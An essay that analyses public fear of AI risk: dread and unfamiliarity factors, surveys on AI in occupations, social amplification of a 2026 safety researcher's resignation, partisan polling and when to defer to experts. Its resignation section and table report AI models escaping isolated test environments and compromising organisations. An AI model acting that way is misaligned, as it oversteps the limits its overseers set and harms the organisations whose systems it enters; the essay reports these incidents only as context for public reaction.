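Travis M. also tested whether people's 16 concerns formed separate groups, and found that a single factor accounted for about 50% of the variation in the answers. Every pair of concerns was positively correlated (0.48 on average), so people who worried more than average about one danger tended to worry more about all the others. Under a two-dimensional theory, one might instead expect weapons and superintelligence to form one group and everyday annoyances, such as low-quality AI content, to form another.

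The two figures express nearly the same result. If every pair of the 16 answers correlated at exactly 0.48, the largest component would account for (1 + 15 × 0.48)/16, or 51%, of their combined variation. With no correlation, it would account for 1/16, or about 6%.

This result is compatible with the two-dimensional theory, because it concerns differences between people, while Slovic's map concerns differences between hazards. Even if everyone agreed that superintelligence is more dreadful than a flood of bad AI articles, the people most worried about one might also be the most worried about the other. A map of the 16 dangers could then have two clear dimensions even though one factor dominates the differences between respondents. Drawing that map would require ratings of how new, controllable and deadly each danger seems, which the survey did not collect.

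The single factor makes it risky to explain one person's alarm by the qualities of a particular danger. If Anna worries more than Ben about superintelligence, she probably also worries more about plagiarism and biased hiring software, neither of which is deadly. An overall bad feeling about AI would produce this pattern, as the affect heuristic predicts, but so would a general tendency to worry or a habit of choosing the top of any scale.

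Rafe and colleagues found evidence that some of this worry is not about AI. Using answers from 5,255 Americans in a Pew Research Center survey, they sorted people into four groups by their views of AI's risks. The most worried group, which they called "Extreme Alarm", made up 29% of the population. Groups that were more concerned about AI also saw speeding, drunk driving and other road hazards as bigger problems in their communities. Speeding is a familiar hazard, so the unfamiliarity of AI cannot explain this link. Rafe and colleagues attribute it to people's worldviews, but a general tendency to worry would explain the data equally well.

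Age, sex, politics, religion and other personal characteristics together explained only 8% of the variation in overall concern in the Clearer Thinking survey. Women and people who described themselves as spiritual were slightly more worried.

Recent research raises a separate problem for the theory at the level of hazards, where it was supposed to work best. When Hussain and colleagues analysed the nine qualities across 1,004 items, two components again accounted for almost 80% of the variation. But most of that came from the first, which correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk. The second explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth. The original theory also treats newness, and whether the people exposed know about the risk, as parts of unfamiliarity, but both were at least as closely related to the first component as to the second.

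If dread and unfamiliarity mostly rise and fall together, citing both as causes of a fear adds little to citing one. People will then usually dread the hazards they find new and poorly understood, and ratings alone can't show which of the two matters. *Public health crisis as a stress test* reports a related problem. In Americans' ratings of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them, the nine scales did not always form the expected two dimensions.

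The choice of items may explain part of this. Hussain and colleagues chose their items mainly by searching thousands of common nouns and verbs for anything that people might see as a risk. A list that runs from harmless activities to mass death will produce one large dimension of badness that makes finer distinctions look minor. If the list included only technologies, few of which are either harmless or certain to kill, unfamiliarity might reappear as a separate dimension.

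### Fear of AI in human jobs

The old scales were designed for hazards like pesticides and power plants, which have no character. People may judge AI partly as they judge other people, by whether it seems competent, fair or well-meaning. *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues, 2024) proposed and tested a version of this idea, that people fear AI in a job when it seems to lack the human traits the job needs.

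They surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a good member of each occupation should be. After watching a one-minute video about AI, they rated how far AI could have each trait "at its full potential". Finally, they rated how afraid they were of AI doing each job.

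For each job, the researchers scored each person from 0 to 8 by counting how many of the eight traits the person thought AI could supply at the level the job required. For example, if someone thinks a doctor's intelligence should be 90 and AI can reach 95, intelligence counts. Warmth does not count if they think it should be 80 and AI can reach only 50.

People feared AI less in jobs where more of the traits matched, as the researchers had predicted in a plan registered before the survey. But each additional match went with only about one point less fear on the 100-point scale, so a person who thought AI could supply all eight traits would typically be about eight points less afraid than one who thought it could supply none. The number of matches explained 0.4% of the variation in individual answers.

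The same measure explained 40% of the variation in average fear across countries and occupations. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, as it did in the early psychometric studies. The 40% also partly reflects general differences between the six jobs, and it fell to 15% when the researchers accounted for them. The theory therefore predicts which jobs a country will fear giving to AI much better than it predicts who in that country will be afraid.

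People's views of what AI could do explained almost none of the variation in average fear by themselves, while their views of what a job required explained 28.5%. Jobs that demand a great deal of a person may also be the ones where failure does the most damage, so part of the apparent effect of missing human traits could be dread of the consequences. Dong and colleagues did not ask participants to rate dread or newness, so their data can't separate the two explanations.

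In all 20 countries, AI judges were the most or second-most frightening of the six roles, and people feared them substantially more than missing traits would predict. Involuntary exposure and lack of control, both part of the original dread scales, may add to the fear, though nobody has measured this. A defendant can't choose the judge or walk away from the verdict, whereas a patient can often ask for another doctor and a reader can ignore a journalist.

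Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, at more than 64 out of 100, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China, at less than 53. An index of how much each country uses, funds and develops AI did not predict fear of AI in any of the six jobs. The United States ranks first on that index and is among the most fearful countries, which is further evidence against the idea that familiarity simply reduces fear. But with only 20 countries, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so the analysis could have missed a moderate effect.

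Human qualities can also make AI more frightening. *Suspicious of AI?* reports that people who see AI as more autonomous are more likely to believe in conspiracies involving it. In the occupations study, people worried when AI seemed less human than the job required, for example not warm enough to be a care worker. People who fear an uncontrollable superintelligence worry instead that it will be too much like a human mind, including by having its own goals. A single scale from machinelike to humanlike would miss this difference, so future studies should ask separately about warmth, competence and independent goals.

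### Is dread a bias when experts share it?

Experts have sometimes treated public dread of nuclear power as an error to correct. Treating dread of AI the same way is harder to justify, because many experts also see loss of human control as a serious danger, and an AI that nobody could stop would come close to the definition of a dreaded hazard.

Nuclear power and AI also differ in how much a catastrophe adds to expected deaths. On the official figures of the 1970s, the worst credible reactor accident added almost nothing, so anyone who focused on it was ignoring how unlikely experts thought it was. By contrast, the median expert's 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 amounts to at least 40 million expected deaths (5% of 800 million), or more than 500,000 a year. On those figures, someone who thinks mostly about the catastrophe is focusing on the largest part of the risk.

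That does not prove the dread is accurate, because experts' own feelings may have influenced the 5%. The professionals of 1979 could base their ratings on death statistics, which probably helps explain why dread had no visible effect on them. AI experts have no such statistics for estimating the chance of a catastrophe. If the public and the experts both respond to the same frightening idea, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

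Whether dread counts as a bias also depends on what "dread" means. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* treats it as the counterpart of the importance of possible consequences, which any sensible risk assessment includes. Dread can also include factual beliefs, which may be right or wrong, about whether AI could escape control or kill many people at once. It can also include an objection to a few companies imposing a danger on everyone, which is a moral judgment that a death count can't refute.

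A gut feeling about AI is a bias when it distorts beliefs about its risks, as when someone who dislikes AI concludes from that alone that an accident is likely. It can also make people slow to change their minds. If engineers developed a reliable way to shut down any AI system, someone who feared AI because it might escape human control should worry less. If they didn't, either they had another reason for their fear or the fear had persisted after the reason for it was gone.

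The same test is less decisive for AI judges. If an AI judge made fewer mistakes than human judges, a person who feared wrongful convictions should be reassured. Someone who still objected might be holding on to a feeling despite the evidence, or might believe that only a human should have the power to send another to prison. Either person could give a fear rating of 80 out of 100, so the rating wouldn't distinguish between these reasons.

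## How do trust, politics and news coverage raise or lower alarm?

The qualities that make a hazard frightening change slowly, but public attention to it can change within days. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that "the world is in peril". His post drew about a million views in two days. When Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, resigned in September with a similar warning, his post drew more than 100 million (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). The qualities that make AI frightening did not change nearly that much in seven months, so something else must explain most of the difference.

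*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposes a framework to describe how media, groups and institutions strengthen or weaken the public response to a hazard.

The process starts with an event, such as an accident or the discovery of a danger. The event's signal is what people think it reveals about the hazard. This signal can be strong even if nobody is hurt. A dispute between scientists, for example, may lead people to think the experts don't understand the danger. If an official resigns for reasons of conscience, people may conclude that those in charge are hiding something.

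Scientists, agencies, journalists, activists and friends then pass the signal on. Each selects part of the message, interprets it and sends out a new version, so modest changes can compound. If four people in a chain each make a message 50% stronger, it arrives about five times as strong. If each weakens it by a third, it arrives at about a fifth of its original strength. Kasperson and colleagues thought that the volume of information, disputes about it, drama and vivid associations all affect how the message changes. During the Three Mile Island accident, for example, people heard the dramatic claim that a hydrogen bubble might blow the top off the reactor within two days.

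People use mental shortcuts, their own values and the opinions of friends and colleagues to decide how to respond to information about a risk. Their responses can have wider effects, such as new regulations or lost sales, and people may respond to those effects in turn. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria, French rivals at first celebrated, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25%, regardless of who made it. Wider effects can also increase the physical danger. After the Three Mile Island accident, operators shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and startup are the riskiest phases of running a reactor.

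The same process can weaken a signal, which Kasperson and colleagues call attenuation. Their examples are radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt and carcinogens from mould in peanut butter. People need some attenuation because nobody could worry about every danger at once, but it can leave serious risks without a response.

Judging whether the public has amplified or attenuated a risk requires a baseline to compare its reaction against. Kasperson and colleagues rejected the idea of a "true" risk that society distorts, but their examples depend on expert assessments of which risks are minor. Expert assessments are a workable baseline for radon, where experts can estimate deaths. For an AI catastrophe, experts' estimates differ so widely that the same public reaction could be too weak by one estimate and far too strong by another.

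For AI, the first strong signals seem to have come from public statements rather than accidents. In *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, Neri and Cozman (2020) applied the framework to Twitter data from 2007 to 2018. They found that people mostly associated AI risk with existential risk, an idea that became popular after the last quarter of 2014, and that experts' statements had driven this rather than actual disasters. "Expert" may be a loose description, since two of the best-known warnings of late 2014 came from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, who were not AI researchers. Twitter users also differ from the general public. Still, the finding is plausible because the worst outcome people associate with AI has never happened.

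### The resignation of September 2026

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, though he did not call it fake. Coxon also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such powerful AI systems.

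Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, soon replied that Coxon was correct. He personally estimated the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means making its goals safe for people. Here a manager of the risk publicly agreed with the critic, whereas in older disputes the people who managed a technology usually reassured the public while outsiders raised the alarm.

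*The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports 159 million views for Coxon's post and 41 million for Hubinger's. A view means that a post appeared on a screen, so the number of people who saw each post is lower. The table lists these statements alongside what the public was learning about AI models at the time. It draws on Newton, Lichtenberg, *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (PBS News, 2026) and *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

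| Time in 2026 | New information about AI models | Warnings and reactions |
|---|---|---|
| July | Two OpenAI models reportedly escaped an isolated test environment | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development |
| By 10 September | Anthropic's models had also escaped test environments and compromised at least three organisations | Coxon resigned, Hubinger agreed with him, and a Senate subcommittee chairman opened an investigation into OpenAI |
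| By 17 September | OpenAI disclosed six more cases of concerning or unexpected behaviour | Heads of AI companies called for a slowdown |

Several facts suggest that publicity mattered more than new evidence. Newton notes that Hubinger had given similar warnings for years, and in a 2022 talk Hubinger guessed that an AI able to kill people would do so. Jan Leike's safety-related resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million views. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, writes that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with *The Wall Street Journal* before posting. Lambert also suspects that Coxon asked advocacy groups to share the post, though he thinks nobody expected it to spread so widely.

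The public was also more inclined to think badly of AI. Lichtenberg points out that a majority came to oppose data centres in February and March 2026, and by September 77% of Americans in one poll were worried about higher electricity prices. Under the affect heuristic, someone who resents AI because of an electricity bill will also find warnings of extinction easier to believe, even though the bill is not evidence about extinction risk.

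Once a warning spreads, its popularity can become a reason to believe it. Economists call this an information cascade. Suppose people judge a claim one after another, and each person's own judgment is right two times in three. If the first two endorse the claim, a third who privately doubts it will see two opinions against one and may reasonably endorse it too. Everyone after that faces the same choice, so a thousand endorsements may contain only as much evidence as the first two. The claim can still be true, and the chance that two independent judges are both wrong is one in nine.

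The argument for new evidence rests on the incidents. In 2022 or 2024, someone who warned that AI might escape human control could not cite models that had entered real organisations' systems during tests. By September 2026 Coxon could, which made the same warning more credible. Lambert considers human extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he also thinks the year's incidents and technical advances had prepared people to listen.

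Publicity is also hard to separate from evidence, because it can tell people things they didn't know. AI researchers already knew Hubinger's estimate, but most people had never heard it. Someone who learned in September that the head of alignment science at a leading company feared extinction had gained new evidence, even though nothing had changed inside the company, but reading the same estimate again should not have changed their view of the risk.

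### Polls before and after the resignation

Gaps between polls can reflect differences in the questions as well as any effect of trust, politics or news coverage. In early 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology would end the human race. Quinnipiac's figure for AI in late September was 73%. The 32-point difference doesn't measure growing alarm, because YouGov asked about any technology and Quinnipiac's wording made concern easier to express.

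Quinnipiac University Poll did ask the same question in March and September. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives changed little, despite six months of incidents and warnings. But people can become more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to make their daily lives worse. YouGov reported quickly rising concern in its poll of 18 to 21 September, so the stability may be limited to certain questions.

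A longer series of surveys, by Pew Research Center (2026), is another reason not to judge public alarm by how widely warnings spread. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52% until June 2026. The rise came soon after the release of ChatGPT, before data centres became a political issue.

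A reasonable change in belief can look like panic in a poll. Suppose everyone in a town puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2%. They also think AI models are twice as likely to break into real systems if a catastrophe is coming as they are if one isn't. When they learn of such break-ins, they should raise their estimate to about 4%. If they all call themselves "concerned" when their estimate is above 3%, the share of concerned people will rise from zero to 100%, although each person's estimate has risen by only about two percentage points.

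Better-timed surveys could narrow down the effect of the resignation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about 1,300 American adults the same core questions about AI in February and March and again in June and July. A third wave could detect a change of roughly four percentage points, but it would combine the effects of everything that had happened since July. A survey that happened to be under way on 8 September would be more informative. People interviewed just before and just after that date would have known about the same earlier incidents, so a sudden difference between their answers would suggest that the posts and the coverage that followed had caused it.

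### The effect of headlines

Experiments can isolate the effect of news coverage because researchers decide who reads what. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to the university's news site. Some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

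In the experiment, headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of one, so coverage can raise alarm even when nothing new has happened. This kind of experiment can't show whether the fear would last for weeks, or how the effect of a few headlines compares with that of a month of constant coverage.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing, and they found no sign that it does. Participants who had read about catastrophe were no less alert to present harms and still worried more about them than about catastrophe. The study had so many participants that it would probably have detected a large distraction effect.

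But distraction may not show up in ratings of concern. A person can give the maximum rating to both extinction and biased hiring software, but a parliamentary committee has to divide limited time between them. Asking participants to split a fixed budget between the two would have been a stricter test. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. On that broader question, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found the distraction argument largely unsupported, because attention to immediate problems had not fallen and had sometimes grown alongside talk of existential risk.

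### Trust in those who give the warnings

Distrust of AI companies can raise or lower alarm. About three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the companies' leaders. People who distrust these leaders may fear that they will mismanage a dangerous technology, but may also dismiss their warnings as self-interested, as some critics do, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

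Coxon was less open to this suspicion. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Giving up that money is good evidence he was sincere, but it does not show he was right. Lambert also believes Coxon acted in good faith, but thinks many employees of the leading AI companies are out of touch and that this distorts their forecasts.

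Americans also trust AI scientists less than other scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) draws on the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys of American adults, with more than 1,500 people in each wave. Respondents judged scientists on 13 statements, each scored from 1 to 5. In the table, higher scores are more favourable, and the last row gives averages calculated from the published scores.

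| Judgment | AI scientists, 2024 | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.55 | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.99 | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.26 | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Benefit me | 3.15 | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |
| Average of all 13 | 2.90 | 2.97 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

People see AI scientists as fairly competent but not very careful. AI scientists scored lowest on avoiding unintended consequences, one of the questions about prudence. Walter and colleagues conclude that this perceived lack of prudence drives the negative view of AI scientists. But the gap in trustworthiness is about as large as the gap in prudence, and slightly larger when AI scientists are compared with scientists in general, so prudence is only part of the explanation.

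People's overall view of AI scientists did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, even though many more people were using AI. The personal benefit score rose by 0.19, a change probably not due to chance, while the trustworthiness score stayed the same. People seem to have found AI more useful without trusting its makers more. This is consistent with other evidence that familiarity with AI affects perceived benefits more than perceived risks.

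Members of the public who give AI experts low scores for prudence may be agreeing with those experts. Many AI researchers themselves doubt that their field is being careful enough, and Hubinger expressed the same doubt about his own company's preparations for superintelligence.

### Is AI becoming a partisan issue?

In 2023, American conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to be concerned about AI ending humanity. By 2026, the share of liberals who were concerned was 17 points higher than the share of conservatives, according to YouGov. Nearly all of the change was among liberals, whose concern rose from 42% to 61%, while conservatives' stayed near 45%.

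Cultural cognition is one theory of how such gaps develop. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues argue that people tend to adopt beliefs about risk that fit the values of the groups they belong to. One person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but that person can lose friends' respect by disagreeing with them about it. So it can make sense for individuals to agree with their group, even if everyone would be better off if they all judged the evidence accurately.

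The theory distinguishes people by whether they favour hierarchy or equality and whether they put the individual or the community first. People who value hierarchy and individual freedom tend to doubt environmental dangers, because accepting them would justify restrictions on business. People who value equality and community tend to take these dangers seriously.

Cultural cognition theory also predicts that knowledge can widen disagreement. In a 2009 experiment on nanotechnology, Kahan and his colleagues found that people with different values saw similar risks when given no information, but disagreed when given balanced information about risks and benefits. In a 2012 study of climate change, people with different values disagreed most when they were good at science and mathematics. Better-informed people may be more skilled at finding reasons for what their group believes.

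The Annenberg surveys showed little of this pattern for AI. Political ideology explained only 2% of the variation in views of AI scientists in 2025, compared with 17% for scientists in general and 31% for climate scientists (measured in 2023). The difference between liberals and conservatives on AI shrank from 0.48 points in 2024 to 0.28 in 2025. The lead author, Dror Walter, said in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* that AI had not become politicized, "at least not yet".

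News habits also mattered little to views of AI scientists. The outlets people used, together with their ideology, explained 49% of the variation in views of climate scientists but only 7% for AI scientists in 2025. News coverage could still have affected views of AI, because comparing audiences would not reveal an effect if every outlet made its audience equally uneasy.

Surveys in 2025 also found little partisan division in concern about AI. In June, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats told Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI, according to prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), which reprints Pew's account. Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats in earlier years. In October, Clearer Thinking found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern, though its sample of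 about 400 could have missed a small one.

Some polls in 2026 found a larger gap between Democrats and Republicans, but the September results showed how much the size of the gap depends on the question. In YouGov's survey about technology in general, Democrats were nine points more likely than Republicans to be concerned about the end of humanity. YouGov's September poll found a 24-point gap, but the two figures can't be compared because the September poll asked how serious AI's risks are.

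Cultural cognition depends on groups having recognisable positions, and American politicians have not yet divided clearly by party over AI. In September, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and the Republican Josh Hawley opened the investigation into OpenAI. Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and the Democratic representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. Tech Brew (2025) describes a split within the Republican Party between populists and supporters of the AI industry, which leaves conservative voters without a single party view to follow. It also reports that 99 senators voted against a moratorium on state AI laws.

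Trust in the messenger may explain liberals' growing concern better than loyalty to a party line. In the Annenberg surveys, liberals rated all three groups of scientists more favourably than conservatives did, so warnings from AI researchers may persuade liberals more. Similarly, Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that warnings from the business leaders Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. But respondents supported the firm's six proposed AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

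Neither group's concern clearly tracks expert assessment. Conservatives' concern about extinction stayed almost the same between 2023 and 2026, even though AI advanced greatly and experts raised their expectations of its impact. Liberals' concern rose, as one might expect, but there is no comparable series of expert estimates to show whether it rose by the right amount. Some of the rise may also reflect changes in who calls themselves liberal. Surveys could test the cultural explanation by measuring what people know about AI as well as how worried they are. If that explanation is correct, the gap between liberals and conservatives should be widest among those who know the most.

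## When should people defer to experts about AI risk?

People might do better to defer to experts about AI risk if headlines and politics can change public alarm without much new evidence. Scholars disagreed about deferring to experts long before the debate about AI risk, because the public and experts can differ for several reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks they often differ because frightened people stop thinking about probability. Paul Slovic thinks the public considers features of a risk that experts leave out. Dan Kahan argues that values influence what everyone, including experts, sees as dangerous.

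### Probability neglect

In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) argued that strong emotions make people focus on how bad an outcome would be and largely ignore how likely it is. His clearest evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people to imagine a study with some chance of either a $20 penalty or a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid taking part.

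The median person would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of the penalty and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. They would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. If avoiding an almost certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about 10 cents, so people offered roughly 70 times too much. By the same reasoning, they offered only five or six times too much to avoid a 1% chance of the penalty.

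Peter Sandman and his colleagues found something similar with more realistic dangers. People saw nuclear waste as much more threatening than radon when the risk was identical. The difference was nearly as large as the effect of making the risk 4,000 times greater.

Sunstein's own experiment was less conclusive. He asked 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the risk was ten times higher, the average payment rose by 173% if he described the cancer plainly, but by only 81% if he described it in gruesome terms. He had predicted this pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant.

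Sunstein concluded from such evidence that specialists who compare costs and benefits should have a large role in regulation, with some protection from public pressure. He wrote that democratic governments should respond to people's "reflective values, not to their blunders". But he thought they should not simply ignore unfounded fears, because fear is unpleasant and can do economic damage. If information fails to calm people, a government may reasonably pay for a cheap measure that does.

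The argument is weakest where nobody knows the probability that people are said to neglect. Participants in the shock experiment knew that the chance was 1%. Sunstein makes an exception for cases where no one can assign probabilities. He thinks it is reasonable in those cases to follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

An AI catastrophe falls between these cases, since experts state probabilities but disagree enormously about them. Maximin may not help much either. At worst, building advanced AI could cause human extinction, but holding it back could allow a pandemic that better AI would have stopped. Sunstein points out that restrictions carry risks too, which creates the same difficulty for the precautionary principle, the idea that people should restrict an activity until science shows it is safe.

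### Values in public and expert judgments

Slovic treats consent, fairness and the potential for catastrophe as part of a risk, so someone can know the death tolls from nuclear power and X-rays and still fear nuclear power more. Sunstein partly agrees. He accepts, for example, that a government should be especially concerned about risks concentrated among poor people. But he thinks probability neglect explains much more of the public's fear of nuclear power, terrorism and sharks than different values do.

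The difficulty with Slovic's view is that a single risk rating mixes values with beliefs about facts. Suppose people rate an AI hiring system's risk at 8 out of 10 instead of 5 because its errors fall mostly on one ethnic group. A regulator who treats the 8 as the size of the danger and then adds a penalty for unfairness has counted the unfairness twice. If people chose 8 partly because they wrongly believe the system makes twice as many errors as it does, the regulator has also built that mistake into the policy.

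In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) argued that many fears Sunstein calls irrational express people's ideas of a good society, so leaving decisions to expert cost-benefit analysis removes those ideas from the law along with the public's errors. *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* (Kahan, 2008) gives the example of people who object to leaving nuclear waste for later generations to deal with. Calculating the chance that those generations will find a solution does not answer that objection.

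Kahan also rejects the view that emotion merely fills in for missing information. If it did, emotion should influence people less when they know more. In an experiment on nanotechnology, it influenced better-informed people more, although he did not consider the result conclusive. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, add that cultural worldviews pervade expert assessments as well as popular ones.

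In *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) replied that cultural cognition is a product of bounded rationality, the limits on people's information and reasoning. People can have admirable values and still be wrong about whether a waste dump causes cancer, and on his view a government can ignore that mistake without ignoring their values.

Kahan and his colleagues spent the next decade testing this reply. If the disagreements came from hasty thinking, the most reflective people should be closest to the experts and to one another. Kahan had found that the most reflective people were the most divided over climate change. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), his account of the research, reports the same pattern for fracking and carrying concealed handguns.

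In one experiment, participants interpreted a small table of results from an invented study. People who were good with numbers were more likely to get it right when the table was about a skin cream, but when it was about gun control, their skill helped mainly if the correct answer suited their politics.

These results count against the assumption that people would agree with experts if they thought harder. They don't show that beliefs shaped by culture deserve deference, because a person can reason skilfully and still misread a table. Most of the evidence also comes from politically divided issues. Politics explained very little of Americans' views of AI scientists in 2025, so Kahan's theory may explain less of the alarm about AI than of the conflict over climate change, at least for now.

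### Questions of fact and questions of value

Much of the dispute over deferring to experts is easier to settle once questions of fact are separated from questions of value. Whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 is a question of fact, even though nobody knows the answer. People who have studied it may have better estimates than others, and can earn deference. How much risk is acceptable, in return for what, and who should bear it are questions of value. AI researchers can inform the answers, for example by explaining which safeguards are feasible, but knowing how AI works does not entitle them to decide for everyone else.

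Values also enter calculations that look purely factual. Fischhoff, in *Risk* (1989), points out that cost-benefit analysts seldom remind readers that their totals ignore who bears the costs and who receives the benefits. A policy that kills 1,000 people in one country and saves 1,001 in another has a net benefit of one life. Adding the two numbers together assumes it is acceptable to impose the deaths on the first country.

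A forecast that defines AI catastrophe only by deaths leaves out a permanent dictatorship that uses AI to control its citizens without killing many of them. Someone who fears that outcome most might accept the forecast completely and still think it measures the wrong thing.

Uncertainty makes it harder to separate questions of fact from questions of value. If the evidence is compatible with a risk anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, a government has to decide which figure to plan for. That depends partly on whether it would be worse to restrict a safe technology or to permit a dangerous one. Experts can narrow the range, but choosing a figure within it is partly a political decision. Sunstein himself accepts that a democratic society may override specialists who have the facts right, if its values justify doing so.

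One way to respect both facts and values is to ask what people would want if they accepted the best available estimates. Pollsters could approximate this by showing a random half of respondents the range of expert forecasts before asking everyone which AI policies they support. If the two halves gave similar answers, ignorance of the forecasts would be a poor explanation for the public's policy views. But some respondents might not believe the forecasts, so pollsters would have to ask about that too.

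### How non-experts can judge experts

Even on questions of fact, people have to decide which experts to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson who can't assess the technical evidence can choose between rival experts. He considers five kinds of evidence: each expert's arguments and how well they answer the other side's, how many other experts agree, what qualified people think of the experts' competence, whether the experts have interests or biases, and how often they have been right before. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* offers policymakers a similar list of questions.

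Counting experts can mislead if many of them repeat one teacher's opinion, much as in an information cascade. People may also misjudge how many experts agree. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011), in *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus*, found that people's values influence whether they think scientists agree.

Goldman is more hopeful about track records because outsiders can often check a result without understanding the method. Someone who knows no astronomy can still see whether an eclipse happens on the day an astronomer predicted.

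In the 2009 article *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed that it deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must contain regular patterns, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players and experienced firefighters usually meet both conditions, while stock pickers and long-range political forecasters usually don't. Kahneman and Klein also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and that a person can be skilled at one part of a job but not another.

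These conditions apply to intuition, but an expert without direct feedback may still have a well-tested theory. Astronomers' predictions of eclipses in 2090, for example, are trustworthy because astronomers have used the same theory to predict many earlier eclipses correctly. Experts on AI catastrophe have neither direct feedback nor a theory that has passed such tests.

Experts can be biased even when they have the same training and evidence. In the 1992 survey by Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as less dangerous than university toxicologists did. The industry toxicologists also had somewhat more confidence in animal tests in general, but many became less confident when the tests suggested that a chemical caused cancer. The survey can't show which group judged more accurately, or whether working in industry changed people's views or attracted people who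 already held them.

Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. This is a good reason not to accept an opinion merely because an expert holds it, but it doesn't make experts and novices equally reliable. A biased toxicologist, for example, still knows that the danger of a chemical depends on the dose.

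AI experts' views also vary with their employer and sex, so a person who defers to "the experts" may be deferring to whichever group answered the survey.

### Near-term harms and AI catastrophe

The table applies the tests to AI-assisted fraud and cyberattacks, which are already happening, and to AI catastrophe.

| Test | AI-assisted fraud and cyberattacks | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Largely about recorded cases | About tests of current models and how future ones might behave |
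| Agreement | Broad that the harm is real | Weak, and experts may share the same few sources |
| Competence | Established professions, such as computer security | No profession covers the whole question |
| Interests | Security firms may gain from alarm, AI companies from calm | Could push estimates up or down |
| Track record | Outsiders can check many forecasts within a year or two | Covers only other, mostly short-term questions |
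| Feedback | Frequent but incomplete | None on the outcome itself |

A bank's fraud team deserves considerable deference about how common AI-assisted scams are, because it sees thousands of cases and learns within weeks which payments were fraudulent. But many victims never report a scam, and victims may not know whether AI was involved. The patterns may also change whenever criminals get a better AI model, so last year's experience can become a poor guide.

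Experts get worse feedback on some near-term harms than on others. An economist who predicts that AI will eliminate jobs may wait years to see the result, and even then may struggle to separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates or trade. People should therefore defer less to forecasts of job losses than to estimates of fraud.

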